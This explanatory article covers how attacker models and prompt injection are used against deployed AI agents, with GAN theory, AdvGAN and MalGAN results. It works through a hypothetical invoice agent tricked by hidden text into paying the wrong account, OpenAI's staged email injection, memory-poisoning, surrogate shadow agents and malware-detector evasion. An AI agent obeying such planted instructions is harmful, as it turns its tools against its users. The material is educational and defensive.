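# Using AI models to attack deployed AI agents: generative adversarial networks, trained attackers and access to agent configuration

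## What is an AI agent, and how can another model be used against it?

An AI agent is a language model connected to software tools that let it take actions such as reading mail, running code or making payments. An outsider who finds an input that makes the agent misbehave can use these abilities too. Searching for such inputs by hand is slow, so researchers, developers and criminals can use a second model, the attacker model, to find inputs that work against the first, the target agent. Most of the models that attack agents today are not generative adversarial networks (GANs), which are pairs of neural networks trained against each other, although popular accounts often use GANs to explain these attacks. An attacker who can read or edit an agent's settings may not need an attacker model.

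### The parts of an agent

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines an agent as any system that combines at least one generative model with "scaffolding" software, which gives the model tools and some discretion in using them (*Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents*, 2026). The model alone only computes which token (a word or piece of a word) is likely to come next in a given sequence. The scaffolding turns this output into actions, usually through a loop described in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026). The model writes out some reasoning, then names a tool and the arguments for it. The scaffolding runs the tool and appends the result to the text, and the model continues from there until the task is done.

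The agent's behaviour in that loop depends on its weights, its configuration and the content it reads. The weights are the numbers inside the neural network, set during training. Few organisations train their own. NIST (2025), in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, notes that a small number of general models underlie a wide range of applications, so a weakness in one model can appear in many companies' agents at once. The configuration is everything outside the weights that fixes how the agent behaves, and it differs from company to company. The content is whatever the agent receives as it works, such as emails, documents, web pages and database query results.

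Take an imaginary company whose agent handles supplier invoices. Suppliers send their invoices by email. The agent opens each one, looks up the order it refers to, compares the amounts and prepares a payment. Its configuration might look like this:

| Item | In the invoice agent | What gives it force |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | The company's standing instructions, such as "pay only against a matching order" | The model reads it |
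| Instruction file | A text file of bookkeeping rules, loaded as trusted guidance, much as coding agents load AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md | The model reads it |
| Stored memory | Notes from earlier sessions, such as which suppliers bill monthly | The model reads it |
| Tool list | Read the mailbox, look up an order, prepare a payment | The model reads the descriptions; the scaffolding runs only the tools on the list |
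| Permissions | Orders: read only. Payment queue: read and write | Software checks each action |
| Approval settings | A clerk must confirm any payment above a set sum | Software holds the payment back |
| Credentials | Logins for the mailbox, the order database and the bank | The outside services check them |
| Model address | Where the scaffolding sends the text for the model to continue | The scaffolding follows it |

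Real configurations vary in file format, and the *AI Agent Configuration* entry in MITRE's public catalogue of attack techniques groups their parts slightly differently. *MalTool* (2026), a paper on malicious tools, notes that an agent's memory, knowledge base and credentials are often stored in the file system of the same device.

The last column of the table matters because instructions and settings constrain an agent differently. According to Anthropic's documentation for its coding agent, Claude Code, the agent treats instruction files and stored memory as "context, not enforced configuration", and the wording of an instruction affects how reliably the model follows it. The client software enforces settings regardless of the model's output. These settings include which model the agent starts with, what it may run without asking and which files it cannot read. For example, if the invoice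 agent's system prompt forbids payments to new bank accounts, the ban works only as long as the model follows it. If the payment software itself rejects new accounts, nothing the model writes can change that, but an attacker who can edit the settings could remove the protection.

### One stream of text

When a clerk asks the invoice agent to process the morning's mail, the scaffolding combines the system prompt, the tool descriptions, the instruction file, the notes from memory and the clerk's request into one long text. It adds tool results as they arrive, including the full text of each invoice. Special markers separate the parts, and Hofer and colleagues stress that nothing else tells them apart. The model's architecture has no separate input for instructions, so a supplier's invoice goes through the same computation as the company's own rules.

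Designers trust some of an agent's inputs more than others. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) sorts the inputs into system and user prompts, which designers generally trust; tool results, which they should not trust; and supply-chain data, meaning retrieved documents and training data. All of these nonetheless share one context, where untrusted text can imitate trusted text.

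In SQL injection, attackers type commands into a web form in the hope that the database behind it will execute them. Developers can prevent this by sending the command and the submitted value separately, so that the database engine never treats the value as a command. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C's 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that language models allow no such fix, because they only predict the next token and do not themselves distinguish instructions from data. Developers can train a model to favour instructions over data, label the data or try to detect attacks, but these measures do not build that distinction into the model. The article concludes that the problem may never go away entirely. This is a judgement about current language models, not a proof, but OpenAI also considers a complete solution unlikely, despite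 having commercial reasons to be more hopeful.

### Prompt injection

Prompt injection exploits the single stream. An attacker hides instructions in content that an agent will read, and the agent follows them as if they came from its user or operator. David C gives the example of a recruiter's system that scores CVs. A candidate adds hidden text telling the model to approve the application, and the model may do so. An attacker could similarly hide text in an invoice to make the invoice agent pay the wrong account.

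NIST calls this indirect prompt injection, because the attacker never talks to the agent. In the direct form, the user types the overriding instructions. Writers on agents, including OpenAI, often say just "prompt injection" when they mean the indirect form. In jailbreaking, a user tries to get prohibited output from a model, such as advice its developer has trained it to refuse, whereas in an indirect injection a third party attacks and the user is often the victim.

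OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) demonstrates an attack on a browser agent during a routine task. A test attacker places a malicious email in a user's inbox, and the user later asks the agent to write an out-of-office reply. The agent comes across the email while working, treats its text as authoritative, and sends the user's resignation to the chief executive instead of writing the reply. OpenAI staged this attack and used it to strengthen the product, so it is evidence of what could happen to that version of the agent, but not of how often it happens to customers.

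An attack on a chatbot would mostly result in a bad answer, but an attack on an agent can do more damage because the agent has tools. David C suggests judging the risk by assuming that the attacker has direct access to every tool the model can call. For the invoice agent, that means a stranger could read the finance mailbox and fill the payment queue, and only the clerk's approval would stop those payments from reaching the bank. The attacker's task is also harder than with a chatbot. Hofer and colleagues count an attack as successful only if the agent carries out the right action with the right arguments, not if it just says it will. They verify this by inspecting the mailbox or the account afterwards.

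### Probing and tweaking

An attacker can work on the invoice agent in two different ways. The first is probing, which means sending inputs, observing the responses and learning from them. A fraudster posing as a supplier can submit an invoice, see whether a payment arrives, a clerk writes back or nothing happens, and then adjust the next invoice. Probing doesn't change the agent. Against simpler systems, it can take surprisingly few queries. NIST reports that recent methods can fool image and other classifiers with typically fewer than 1,000 queries, using only the classifier's outputs. An agent that handles money offers fewer chances, since every failed attempt may alert someone. David C recommends watching for failed tool calls because an attacker will probably have to refine an attack, and the early versions leave traces.

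The second is tweaking, which means altering the agent through its configuration, memory, tools or weights. Someone with access to the company's files could add a line to the instruction file, raise the sum above which a clerk must approve, or change the model address to point to their own server. These changes require access rather than a cleverly worded invoice, and whether attackers get that access depends as much on ordinary computer security as on AI. According to MITRE's *Local AI Agent*, whoever takes control of an agent's behaviour effectively gains the agent's own level of access.

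NIST's taxonomy lists four capabilities that an attacker of a generative system may have: control of training data, query access to the model, control of resources the model will read, and control of the model's parameters. An attacker can use query access and resource control to probe the model, and control of the parameters or training data to tweak its weights. The list doesn't include the ability to change a system prompt, a tool list or an approval setting. NIST leaves attacks on the platforms that run AI systems to conventional cybersecurity. That is a defensible division of labour, but anyone who works only from the list could overlook the configuration.

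The two operations are harder to tell apart when an agent has long-term memory. *From Storage to Steering* (2026) describes attacks in which one or a few turns of normal conversation lead an agent to write instructions into that memory. The attacker needs no special privileges and does not plant a tool. The conversation looks like a probe, but it changes the agent, and the stored text can influence which tools the agent chooses in later tasks. Separating user notes from system rules does not rule out these attacks, because the planted text is in the user's part of the memory, which the agent still consults when planning.

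### How much the attacker knows

Researchers classify attacks by what the attacker can see. An attacker with black-box access sees only outputs, one with white-box access sees everything, including the weights, and grey-box access covers the cases in between.

The fraudulent supplier has black-box access to the invoice agent. A former contractor who remembers the system prompt and the names of the tools has grey-box access, even without having seen the weights. White-box access would require both the weights and the configuration. If the company runs an open-weight model, anyone can download the weights, but an outsider would still need the configuration. If the company rents a closed model, an outsider would have to steal the weights. Knowing the configuration is also different from controlling it, so the contractor may know the whole system prompt but be unable to change it.

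Grey-box access is a realistic assumption for many agents. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) assumes that attackers may know the available tools and, particularly in open-source deployments, the system prompt. It also assumes that they may infer the current task from what the agent does, but have no access to the model itself. *MemMorph* (2026) shows one use of such knowledge. Because repeatedly querying a deployed agent is impractical, the attacker builds a local "shadow agent" with the same tools and system-prompt template and prepares the attack on that. The shadow agent serves as a surrogate model, a copy or imitation of the target. The contractor could use one to test the attack privately and correct early mistakes before trying it on the invoice agent.

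Papers apply these labels to different things. Hofer and colleagues call an attacker "black-box" if it can only query the model, but they assume that the same attacker fully knows the agent's design, including its prompt templates and tool descriptions. This assumption follows Kerckhoffs's principle, the rule in cryptography that security should not depend on keeping the design secret. Their black-box attacker is a grey-box one when the label covers the whole agent, and the fraudulent supplier would have a harder time than this attacker. Hofer and colleagues also treat knowledge of the user's exact task separately from access to the model.

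White-box attacks are useful in defence. NIST gives testing against the worst case as the main reason for studying them, and developers already have white-box access to their own models. OpenAI lets its internal attacker model see the target agent's reasoning, which outsiders cannot see, in the hope of finding weaknesses before outside attackers do.

### Four meanings of "adversarial"

The word "adversarial" appears in the names of several techniques, and much of the confusion about GANs comes from there.

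An adversarial example is an input altered, often very slightly, so that a model gets it wrong. NIST cites researchers who defeated a road-sign classifier by putting black and white stickers on the signs. The term applies whether a person, a mathematical procedure or another model produced the input.

Adversarial training is a defence in which the developer generates attacks against a model and trains the model on them, paired with the correct responses, so that it learns to resist such attacks. The correct response for an image classifier is the right label, while for the invoice agent it would be to carry on with the clerk's task and ignore the planted instruction.

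A generative adversarial network (GAN) is a model that generates data, built by training two networks against each other so that both improve. The generator produces samples, such as images, and the discriminator judges whether a sample is real. This training need not involve an attack on a deployed system. NIST lists GANs as one type of generative model, alongside diffusion models and the GPT family.

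An attacker model is any model trained or directed to produce inputs that make another system fail. It can be a GAN's generator, but it usually isn't when the target is a language-model agent. Hofer and colleagues use an existing language model, GPT-5, and direct it with written instructions. It proposes an injection, the target agent responds, a third model scores the response from 1 to 10, and the attacker model revises its attempt. OpenAI instead uses reinforcement learning to train a language model as an attacker, rewarding it for attacks that work. Some automated attacks use no attacker model. For example, the other method that Hofer and colleagues test uses the target's own weights to calculate which tokens to swap.

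These arrangements resemble a GAN in that one model generates attempts and another model's scores guide the next one. They differ in that the scoring model judges whether the agent misbehaved, not whether a sample looks real, as a GAN's discriminator does. The target also normally stays fixed while the attacker searches. OpenAI comes closest to a GAN, since it retrains its browser agent on the attacks its attacker model finds and then searches for new ones. But both sides are language models, and the procedure is adversarial training rather than a GAN.

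## How does a generative adversarial network work?

*Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, 2014) introduced the GAN, a way to build a model that produces new data resembling a given collection, such as photographs of faces. Many earlier methods tried to calculate how probable each possible image was, which often took too much computation to do exactly. A GAN skips that calculation because its generator learns from the discriminator's judgements instead. Goodfellow and colleagues compare the generator to a team of counterfeiters and the discriminator to the police. Competition makes both sides improve until nobody can tell the counterfeit notes from genuine ones.

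### The two networks and how they train

The generator G turns noise z, a list of random numbers drawn from a simple distribution, into a sample G(z), such as an image. Different noise gives different images, so the generator implicitly defines a probability distribution over images, p_g. The training set contains examples from the distribution of real data, p_data, which is itself unknown. The discriminator D takes an image x, real or generated, and outputs D(x), its estimate of the probability that x is real.

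A single formula scores both networks:

min_G max_D E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))]

E is the average over real samples x in the first term and over noise z in the second, and the logarithms are natural. The first term is close to 0 when the discriminator gives real samples values near 1, and very negative when it gives them values near 0. The second term does the reverse for generated samples. Training changes the discriminator to raise the total and the generator to lower it. The generator can affect only the second term, since it has no influence on real samples. Whatever one network gains the other loses, so this is a zero-sum game.

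Training alternates between the two:

1. Draw a batch of noise and a batch of real samples. With the generator fixed, change the discriminator's weights by a small step in the direction that raises the score. Repeat this k times.
2. Draw a new batch of noise. With the discriminator fixed, change the generator's weights by a small step in the direction that lowers the score.
3. Go back to the first step.

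Goodfellow and colleagues trained the discriminator for one step per generator step (k = 1), the option that needs the least computation. Training the discriminator fully before each generator step would take too much computation, and on a finite training set the discriminator would start to memorise the examples.

The generator never receives a real image. In the second step, an algorithm called backpropagation calculates how a small change to each pixel would alter the discriminator's output, and then how each of the generator's weights would alter the pixels. The generator learns about the data only through these calculations. Ian Goodfellow's *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) suggests that the discriminator is therefore more like a teacher than an adversary. The method needs outputs that can change by small amounts. Words can't change gradually the way a pixel's brightness can, so models that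 write text need a different training method.

### What the generator ends up minimising

Goodfellow and colleagues prove what the game achieves under ideal conditions. The proof starts by fixing the generator and asking for the best possible discriminator. At any particular sample x, the discriminator's output contributes

p_data(x) log D(x) + p_g(x) log(1 − D(x))

to the score. Setting the derivative with respect to D(x) to zero gives p_data(x)/D(x) = p_g(x)/(1 − D(x)), and solving for D(x) gives the best discriminator:

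D*(x) = p_data(x) / (p_data(x) + p_g(x))

This is the probability that x is real if real and generated samples are equally common. It is 1 where only real data occur, 0 where only generated samples occur, and ½ where both are equally likely.

The next step is to put D* back into the score and see what is left for the generator to minimise. The result involves the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another. KL(p ‖ q) is the average of log(p(x)/q(x)) over samples from p. If m is the equal mixture of the two distributions, (p_data + p_g)/2, then D*(x) is half of p_data(x)/m(x), and 1 − D*(x) is half of p_g(x)/m(x). Each half contributes −log 2 to the score, so the total is

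−log 4 + KL(p_data ‖ m) + KL(p_g ‖ m) = −log 4 + 2 JSD(p_data, p_g)

JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, the average of those two KL terms. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical. So the generator's lowest possible score against a perfect discriminator is −log 4, about −1.386, which it reaches only by reproducing the data distribution exactly. D* is then ½ everywhere, and the discriminator can do no better than guess.

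A weighted coin shows the numbers at work. Suppose the real coin lands heads 80 percent of the time, while the generator so far produces heads and tails equally often. The discriminator sees one toss and must estimate whether it came from the real coin. For heads, its best output is 0.8/(0.8 + 0.5), or about 0.615. For tails, it is 0.2/(0.2 + 0.5), or about 0.286. The score is then

0.8 log 0.615 + 0.2 log 0.286 + 0.5 log 0.385 + 0.5 log 0.714 ≈ −1.285

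This is about 0.101 above the minimum, so the Jensen–Shannon divergence is about 0.051. The table gives the same calculation for other generators, each against its own best discriminator.

| Generator's share of heads | Best output for heads | Best output for tails | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.615 | 0.286 | −1.285 |
| 0.6 | 0.571 | 0.333 | −1.338 |
| 0.7 | 0.533 | 0.400 | −1.373 |
| 0.8 | 0.500 | 0.500 | −1.386 |
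| 1.0 | 0.444 | 1.000 | −1.237 |

In the first row, each head the generator produces contributes log(1 − 0.615), or −0.956, while each tail contributes −0.336. The generator can therefore lower the score by producing more heads, which brings it closer to the real coin. If it takes small steps and the discriminator fully adjusts after each one, it reaches 0.8 and stays there.

Goodfellow and colleagues prove this convergence for the general case too, but their proof assumes that training can adjust the distribution p_g directly. Real training adjusts the weights of a neural network, and the score is not a convex function of those weights, so the guarantee does not apply. In their 2014 paper, they acknowledge this gap and point to how well neural networks perform in practice. Their own evidence was a set of generated handwritten digits, faces and small photographs, which they described as at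 least competitive with the output of the better models of the time.

### Vanishing gradients

Early in training, the generator's images look nothing like real ones, and the discriminator rejects them with near certainty. The generator should learn fastest at this stage, but the original formula gives it almost nothing to learn from. The discriminator computes a raw score and converts it to a probability D between 0 and 1. The slope of log(1 − D) with respect to that raw score has size D. If the discriminator gives a fake a 0.001 chance of being real, the slope is 0.001, and the generator hardly changes.

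In the same paper, Goodfellow and colleagues proposed a remedy now known as the non-saturating loss. The generator maximises log D(G(z)) instead of minimising log(1 − D(G(z))). The slope then has size 1 − D, or 0.999 for the same fake. The equilibrium is unchanged, but the two networks no longer optimise one score in opposite directions, so the game is no longer zero-sum and the derivation above does not apply.

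The problem can persist even after the generator improves, according to *Towards Principled Methods for Training Generative Adversarial Networks* (Arjovsky and Bottou, 2017). A colour image of 64 by 64 pixels consists of 12,288 numbers. If a generator makes such images from 100 random numbers, its possible outputs form something like a thin sheet in the space of all images, and real photographs probably do too. Two such sheets almost never overlap by more than a negligible amount, even when they are very close together. Arjovsky and Bottou prove that a perfect discriminator then exists and that its output is flat almost everywhere on both sheets. They also prove that the Jensen–Shannon divergence is at its maximum, log 2, however close the sheets are, so a generator whose images are almost right gets the same score as one whose images are hopeless.

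They also tested this on a working image GAN. They trained it for 1, 10 or 25 passes through the data, then froze the generator and trained a new discriminator from scratch. The new discriminator sometimes reached perfect accuracy in fewer than 50 steps, even against the generator trained for 25 passes, whose images looked remarkably good. With the original loss, the gradient reaching the generator shrank by five orders of magnitude within 4,000 discriminator steps, even in the best case. Whoever trains a GAN this way has to stop training the discriminator at the right moment, because the generator's gradient is inaccurate if the discriminator is poorly trained and vanishes if it is trained too well.

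The non-saturating loss avoids the shrinking gradient, but in the same experiment its gradients grew quickly and became noisier as the discriminator improved. The resulting updates made the images worse. Arjovsky and Bottou also showed that, when the discriminator is optimal, this loss minimises KL(p_g ‖ p_data) minus twice the Jensen–Shannon divergence. The minus sign means that part of the update pushes the two distributions apart.

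### Mode collapse

A data set usually contains several clusters, or modes, such as the ten digits in a collection of handwritten numbers. In mode collapse, a generator produces only a few of them. For example, it might draw convincing 1s but never a 7. Goodfellow and colleagues warned of this problem in 2014 and called it "the Helvetica scenario". They attributed it to training the generator too much without updating the discriminator, so that many different noise inputs produce the same output.

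This happens with the coin if the discriminator from the first row of the table, which outputs 0.615 for heads and 0.286 for tails, stays fixed while the generator trains to completion. Each head lowers the score more than a tail does, so the generator does best by producing heads every time rather than 80 percent of the time. The discriminator evaluates each toss separately, so its fixed outputs don't reflect that heads have become too common. Once the discriminator has caught up, in the last row of the table, the score is −1.237, which is worse for the generator than at the start, and the discriminator rates tails as certain to be real. If the generator again trains to completion while this discriminator stays fixed, it will switch to producing only tails.

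Researchers have disagreed about how much the loss function contributes to mode collapse. Arjovsky and Bottou note that KL(p_g ‖ p_data), the term in the non-saturating loss, penalises fake-looking samples very heavily and missing parts of the data very lightly. That would produce the sharp but repetitive images typical of GANs. The *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* gives two reasons to doubt that this is the whole explanation. GANs trained to minimise the opposite divergence, KL(p_data ‖ p_g), which penalises omissions heavily, still settle on a small number of modes. GANs also often produce fewer modes than the network can represent, whereas KL(p_g ‖ p_data) favours covering as many as it can. The tutorial concludes that the training procedure is responsible. The first reason is stronger because it describes what happened when researchers changed the divergence, and the coin example also collapses without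 the non-saturating loss.

### Cycling

Even when the two networks stay evenly matched, they may circle the equilibrium without reaching it. A simple example is a game with the score f(x, y) = xy. One player controls x and tries to lower the score, and the other controls y and tries to raise it. The equilibrium is at x = 0, y = 0, where neither player can gain by changing only their own number.

Suppose both players take a gradient step of size η at the same moment. The slope of xy is y in the x direction and x in the y direction, so the new values are x − ηy and y + ηx. Squaring and adding them gives

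(x − ηy)² + (y + ηx)² = (1 + η²)(x² + y²)

because the cross terms cancel. The squared distance from the equilibrium grows by a factor of 1 + η² at every step, whatever the starting point, so the players spiral outwards. With η = 0.1, they need about 63 steps to go round once, and end that circuit about 37 percent further from the equilibrium than they began. With η = 0.01, a circuit takes about 628 steps and adds only about 3 percent, but the spiral still leads outwards. *Optimistic mirror descent in saddle-point problems* (2018) finds that steps which shrink towards zero as training proceeds can fail in the same way, and says that in GANs the effect can lead to mode collapse or to cycling between modes.

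In *A Variational Inequality Perspective on Generative Adversarial Networks*, Gidel, Berard and colleagues (2018) show that a Wasserstein GAN, described below, reduces to a game of the same form as this example when both of its networks are linear. They also compare simultaneous steps with alternating ones, in which y responds to the value x has just moved to. With alternating steps, the spiral stops growing, but the players keep circling without settling. The *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* recommended simultaneous steps based on experience, whereas *Near-optimal Local Convergence of Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent for Minimax Optimization* (2021) reports that practitioners have widely used alternating ones.

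Gidel and colleagues discuss two remedies from older work on optimisation. The first is to average the positions over time, which works for alternating steps because the average of a circle is its centre. The second is to look one step ahead, calculate the gradient there and apply it from the current position. In the game above, this multiplies the squared distance from the equilibrium by 1 − η² + η⁴ at each step, or 0.9901 when η = 0.1, so the players spiral inwards. On a standard set of small photographs, they improved two common measures of image quality by 4 to 6 percent over an earlier method, a modest gain for a method that solves the simple game completely. Real GANs are not linear, and with ordinary neural networks an equilibrium of the usual kind may not exist.

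### The Wasserstein variant

*Wasserstein GAN* (Arjovsky, Chintala and Bottou, 2017) replaced the Jensen–Shannon divergence with the Wasserstein distance, or earth mover's distance, which takes account of how far apart two distributions lie. With each distribution pictured as a pile of earth, the distance is the least work needed to reshape one pile into the other, where work is the amount of earth moved times how far it moves. If heads and tails are one unit apart, turning the fair coin into the weighted one means moving 0.3 of the probability by one unit, so the distance is 0.3.

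The difference between the Jensen–Shannon divergence and the Wasserstein distance matters when the real and generated distributions don't overlap. Arjovsky and colleagues give the example of real data spread along a vertical line, and a generator that produces the same line shifted sideways by θ. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is log 2, about 0.693, for every shift except zero, so it is the same at a shift of 5 as at 0.01. The Wasserstein distance is the size of the shift, so it falls steadily as the generator moves towards the data, and the generator always has a gradient to follow.

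Computing this distance directly is impractical, but a mathematical result called Kantorovich–Rubinstein duality turns it into another game between two networks:

min_G max_f E[f(x)] − E[f(G(z))]

The function f replaces the discriminator, and Arjovsky and colleagues call it a critic. It outputs any real number instead of a probability, and training raises its average score for real samples as far as possible above its average score for generated ones. Its slope may not exceed 1 anywhere, because otherwise the critic could widen the gap indefinitely by scaling up all its scores. Arjovsky and colleagues limited the slope by clipping every weight in the critic to between −0.01 and 0.01, which keeps the slope below some fixed value, but they called this a "clearly terrible" way to do it. Later versions penalise steep slopes or rescale the critic's weights instead.

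The critic can train close to its optimum before each generator step because its gradient does not vanish as the critic improves. Arjovsky and colleagues trained it for five steps per generator step. They trained standard and Wasserstein GANs on pictures of bedrooms, using three generator designs. The standard GAN did well with one design, failed to learn with the second and showed marked mode collapse with the third, while the Wasserstein GAN produced usable images with all three. The Wasserstein GAN's training score also improved as its images did. In the standard GAN, the estimate of the Jensen–Shannon divergence often stayed near its maximum or rose, even while the images improved.

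Arjovsky and colleagues saw no mode collapse in any of these experiments and argued that training the critic to its optimum makes it impossible, but real critics only approximate that optimum. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, says that the Wasserstein variant does not remove mode collapse or make the training problem convex, and that nothing guarantees a neural network will find the ideal critic. Training still became unstable at times, for example at high learning rates. The variant does not prevent cycling either, since the linear GAN that Gidel and colleagues reduced to the game xy was a Wasserstein GAN.

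### Why a GAN is not an attack

All of these changes concern how reliably the generator achieves its goal of imitating the data. Suppose someone trains a GAN on every invoice that real suppliers have sent to the company with the invoice agent. If training succeeds completely, the generator produces invoices of the same kinds and in the same proportions as the real ones, so the agent mishandles generated invoices exactly as often as real ones. The same is true of any outside system, however fragile. A fraudster may still find the generator useful for making a forgery look ordinary, but training it doesn't involve searching for the unusual invoice that makes the agent pay the wrong account. The discriminator can't guide such a search either, because an invoice can pass as real without changing what the agent does.

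To turn a GAN against an outside system, an attacker has to add a term to the generator's objective that rewards it when the target fails, or replace the objective altogether. Researchers have attacked classifiers with GANs modified in this way. An added term moves the equilibrium away from faithful imitation. For example, if an outside system makes a mistake whenever the coin shows tails, the attacker can take the share of tails, multiply it by a weight, and subtract the result from the score the generator tries to minimize. With a weight of about 0.62, the generator settles on 50 percent tails instead of the real coin's 20 percent. With a weight of 2, it settles on about 90 percent, and the discriminator can tell its tosses from real ones much more easily. The attacker therefore has to choose how much realism to give up for more failures. Calculating the added term also requires responses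 from the target or a surrogate model, which an ordinary GAN doesn't need.

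## How have generative adversarial networks been used to attack other systems?

In 2017 and 2018, researchers used GANs to attack image classifiers, malware detectors, passwords and fingerprint readers. Some of these attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time in the laboratory, mostly against undefended targets that the attacker could query freely. Evidence that criminals use such methods is much harder to find.

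### AdvGAN: small changes to images

*Generating Adversarial Examples with Adversarial Networks* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2018) introduced AdvGAN, which extends the ordinary GAN objective with a reward for fooling an outside classifier. Its generator starts from a real image x instead of noise and outputs a change G(x), a number to add to each pixel. The discriminator then estimates whether the resulting image x + G(x) is unaltered, and the target classifier f labels it. The attacker chooses in advance the wrong label t that f should give, such as "7" for a picture of a 1.

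The combined loss has three parts:

L = L_adv + α L_GAN + β L_hinge

L_adv = E[ℓ_f(x + G(x), t)]

L_GAN = E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(x + G(x)))]

L_hinge = E[max(0, ‖G(x)‖ − c)]

L_adv measures how far the classifier is from giving the label t. In their experiments, Xiao and colleagues took the classifier's highest score for any other label, subtracted its score for t, and counted negative results as zero. If t is "7" and the classifier scores "1" at 5 and "7" at 2, the loss is 3, and it falls to zero once the score for "7" matches the score for "1". L_GAN is the usual GAN score with altered images in place of generated ones, so it penalizes the generator for changes that the discriminator can detect. L_hinge is zero until the overall size of the change, ‖G(x)‖, exceeds a limit c. The weights α and β set how much realism and small changes count relative to fooling the classifier. Training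 adjusts the generator and the discriminator but not the classifier.

On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, the full loss produced the attacker's chosen label for 98.3 percent of altered images, compared with 91.1 percent without the discriminator. The discriminator helped the attack even though both versions had to keep each pixel within the same distance of its original value. This is surprising because in the weighted coin example, the attacker had to give up realism to get more failures. Xiao and colleagues suggest that AdvGAN may do well because its images stay close to real ones, but this comparison covers only one data set.

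This version is called semi-white-box. The attacker needs the classifier's weights during training, because the gradients pass back through the classifier to the generator. Once trained, the generator can alter any new image without the classifier. Excluding training time, it altered 1,000 images in less than 0.01 seconds, while a method that optimises each image separately took more than three hours.

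In the black-box version, the attacker trains a surrogate model to reproduce the target's outputs, then passes the gradients through the surrogate instead of the target. Xiao and colleagues tried two ways of training the surrogate. With static distillation, they trained it once, on ordinary images, and then trained the generator against it. With dynamic distillation, they alternated between updating the generator against the current surrogate and retraining the surrogate on the target's outputs for the newly altered images. The table gives the attack success rate, here the share of altered images that received the attacker's chosen label. The last two targets classify images from CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs.

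| Target | Images | Accuracy on unaltered images | Success, surrogate trained once | Success, surrogate kept up to date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | Digits | 99.0% | 30.7% | 93.4% |
| Model B | Digits | 99.2% | 66.6% | 90.1% |
| Model C | Digits | 99.1% | 87.3% | 94.0% |
| ResNet | Photographs | 92.4% | 10.3% | 78.5% |
| Wide ResNet | Photographs | 95.0% | 13.3% | 81.8% |

A surrogate trained only on ordinary images may imitate the target well on those but badly on altered ones. The generator then finds changes that fool the surrogate but not the target. Training the surrogate on the target's answers to the generator's latest images corrects these errors. The surrogate had the same design as Model C, which probably explains why even the static version did well against that model.

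The changes were also hard to see. Xiao and colleagues altered 100 larger photographs, and Inception v3, a widely used classifier, assigned the attacker's chosen label to all of them. They then showed 50 people pairs of original and altered photographs for two seconds and asked which looked more realistic. The participants picked the altered photograph in 49.4 percent of 500 choices, about the rate expected from guessing.

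AdvGAN did far worse against classifiers that had undergone adversarial training. In the semi-white-box tests, its success rate fell to between 5.6 and 18.7 percent on digits and between 13.9 and 29.5 percent on photographs, though it still beat two older attacks in all but one of the comparisons. The attacker prepared the images on the undefended model without knowing about the defence, so an adaptive attack might have done better. AdvGAN also took first place among black-box entries in a public contest to attack a defended digit classifier. The "92.76% accuracy" reported in the abstract is the share of altered digits that the classifier still identified correctly, so the attack succeeded about 7 percent of the time.

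### MalGAN: learning from a detector's verdicts

*Generating Adversarial Malware Examples for Black-Box Attacks Based on GAN* (Hu and Tan, 2017) applied a similar idea to malware detectors, which classify programs as malicious or harmless. Its system, MalGAN, works only on lists of 160 ones and zeros, not on the programs themselves. Each digit records whether a program calls a particular system function. The attacker knows which functions the detector looks at and can get its verdict on any list, but knows nothing about the detector's model.

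A black-box detector outputs only "malicious" or "harmless". Most small changes to the input don't affect that verdict, and the others flip it abruptly, so the generator has no gradient to learn from. Some detectors have no useful gradient internally either. A decision tree, for example, is a chain of yes-or-no tests, so its output also changes in jumps.

Hu and Tan therefore trained a neural network, which they called the substitute detector, to predict the verdicts. It outputs a probability, which does change gradually. Each round of training went as follows:

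1. The generator took a batch of malware lists, together with some random noise, and added features to them.
2. The real detector gave verdicts on the altered lists and on a batch of harmless ones.
3. The substitute learned to reproduce those verdicts, whether or not they were correct.
4. The generator adjusted its weights to lower the substitute's estimate that the altered lists were malicious.

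The generator could turn zeros into ones but never the reverse, because removing a function that a program relies on could break it.

MalGAN fits the name GAN less well than AdvGAN does, because the substitute that takes the discriminator's place does a different job. When an altered list gets past the real detector, the substitute is trained to classify it as harmless, and both networks' losses fall, so the substitute isn't the generator's opponent. It also doesn't compare generated samples with real ones, so nothing in the objective keeps the altered lists looking ordinary.

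Hu and Tan collected 180,000 programs, about 30 percent of them malware, and used MalGAN to attack six kinds of detector. The detectors caught between 92 and 96 percent of the malware in the test set before the attack, and between 0 and 0.2 percent afterwards. When MalGAN and the detectors learned from separate collections of programs, which is closer to a real attacker's situation, detection still fell to 2.1 percent for decision trees, 0.8 percent for a random forest (a large group of decision trees that vote), and practically zero for the rest.

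An older gradient method did badly in the same setting. It used a substitute trained once on ordinary data, and the random forest still caught 91 percent of the altered test samples. Hu and Tan attribute this to the substitute no longer resembling the real detector on such unusual inputs. AdvGAN's static version failed in a similar way, so in both studies much of the gain seems to have come from querying the target with samples the attack had produced, which an attacker can do without a GAN.

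Hu and Tan then simulated a defender's response by retraining the random forest on MalGAN's output, and it caught 100 percent of those samples. When they retrained MalGAN against the new detector, detection fell back to 0 percent within one pass through the data. Ten repetitions gave the same result. They concluded that detectors based on machine learning could hardly work against such an attacker.

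That conclusion depends on the generous assumption that the attacker gets a copy of each new detector and can query it without limit. Judging by the size of the data set, MalGAN needed the detector to classify roughly 32,000 altered samples per pass, or about 1.3 million over the 40 or so passes it took to bring detection close to zero. The published rates also cover only malware, so they don't show how many harmless programs the retrained detector would have flagged.

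### From a feature list to a working program

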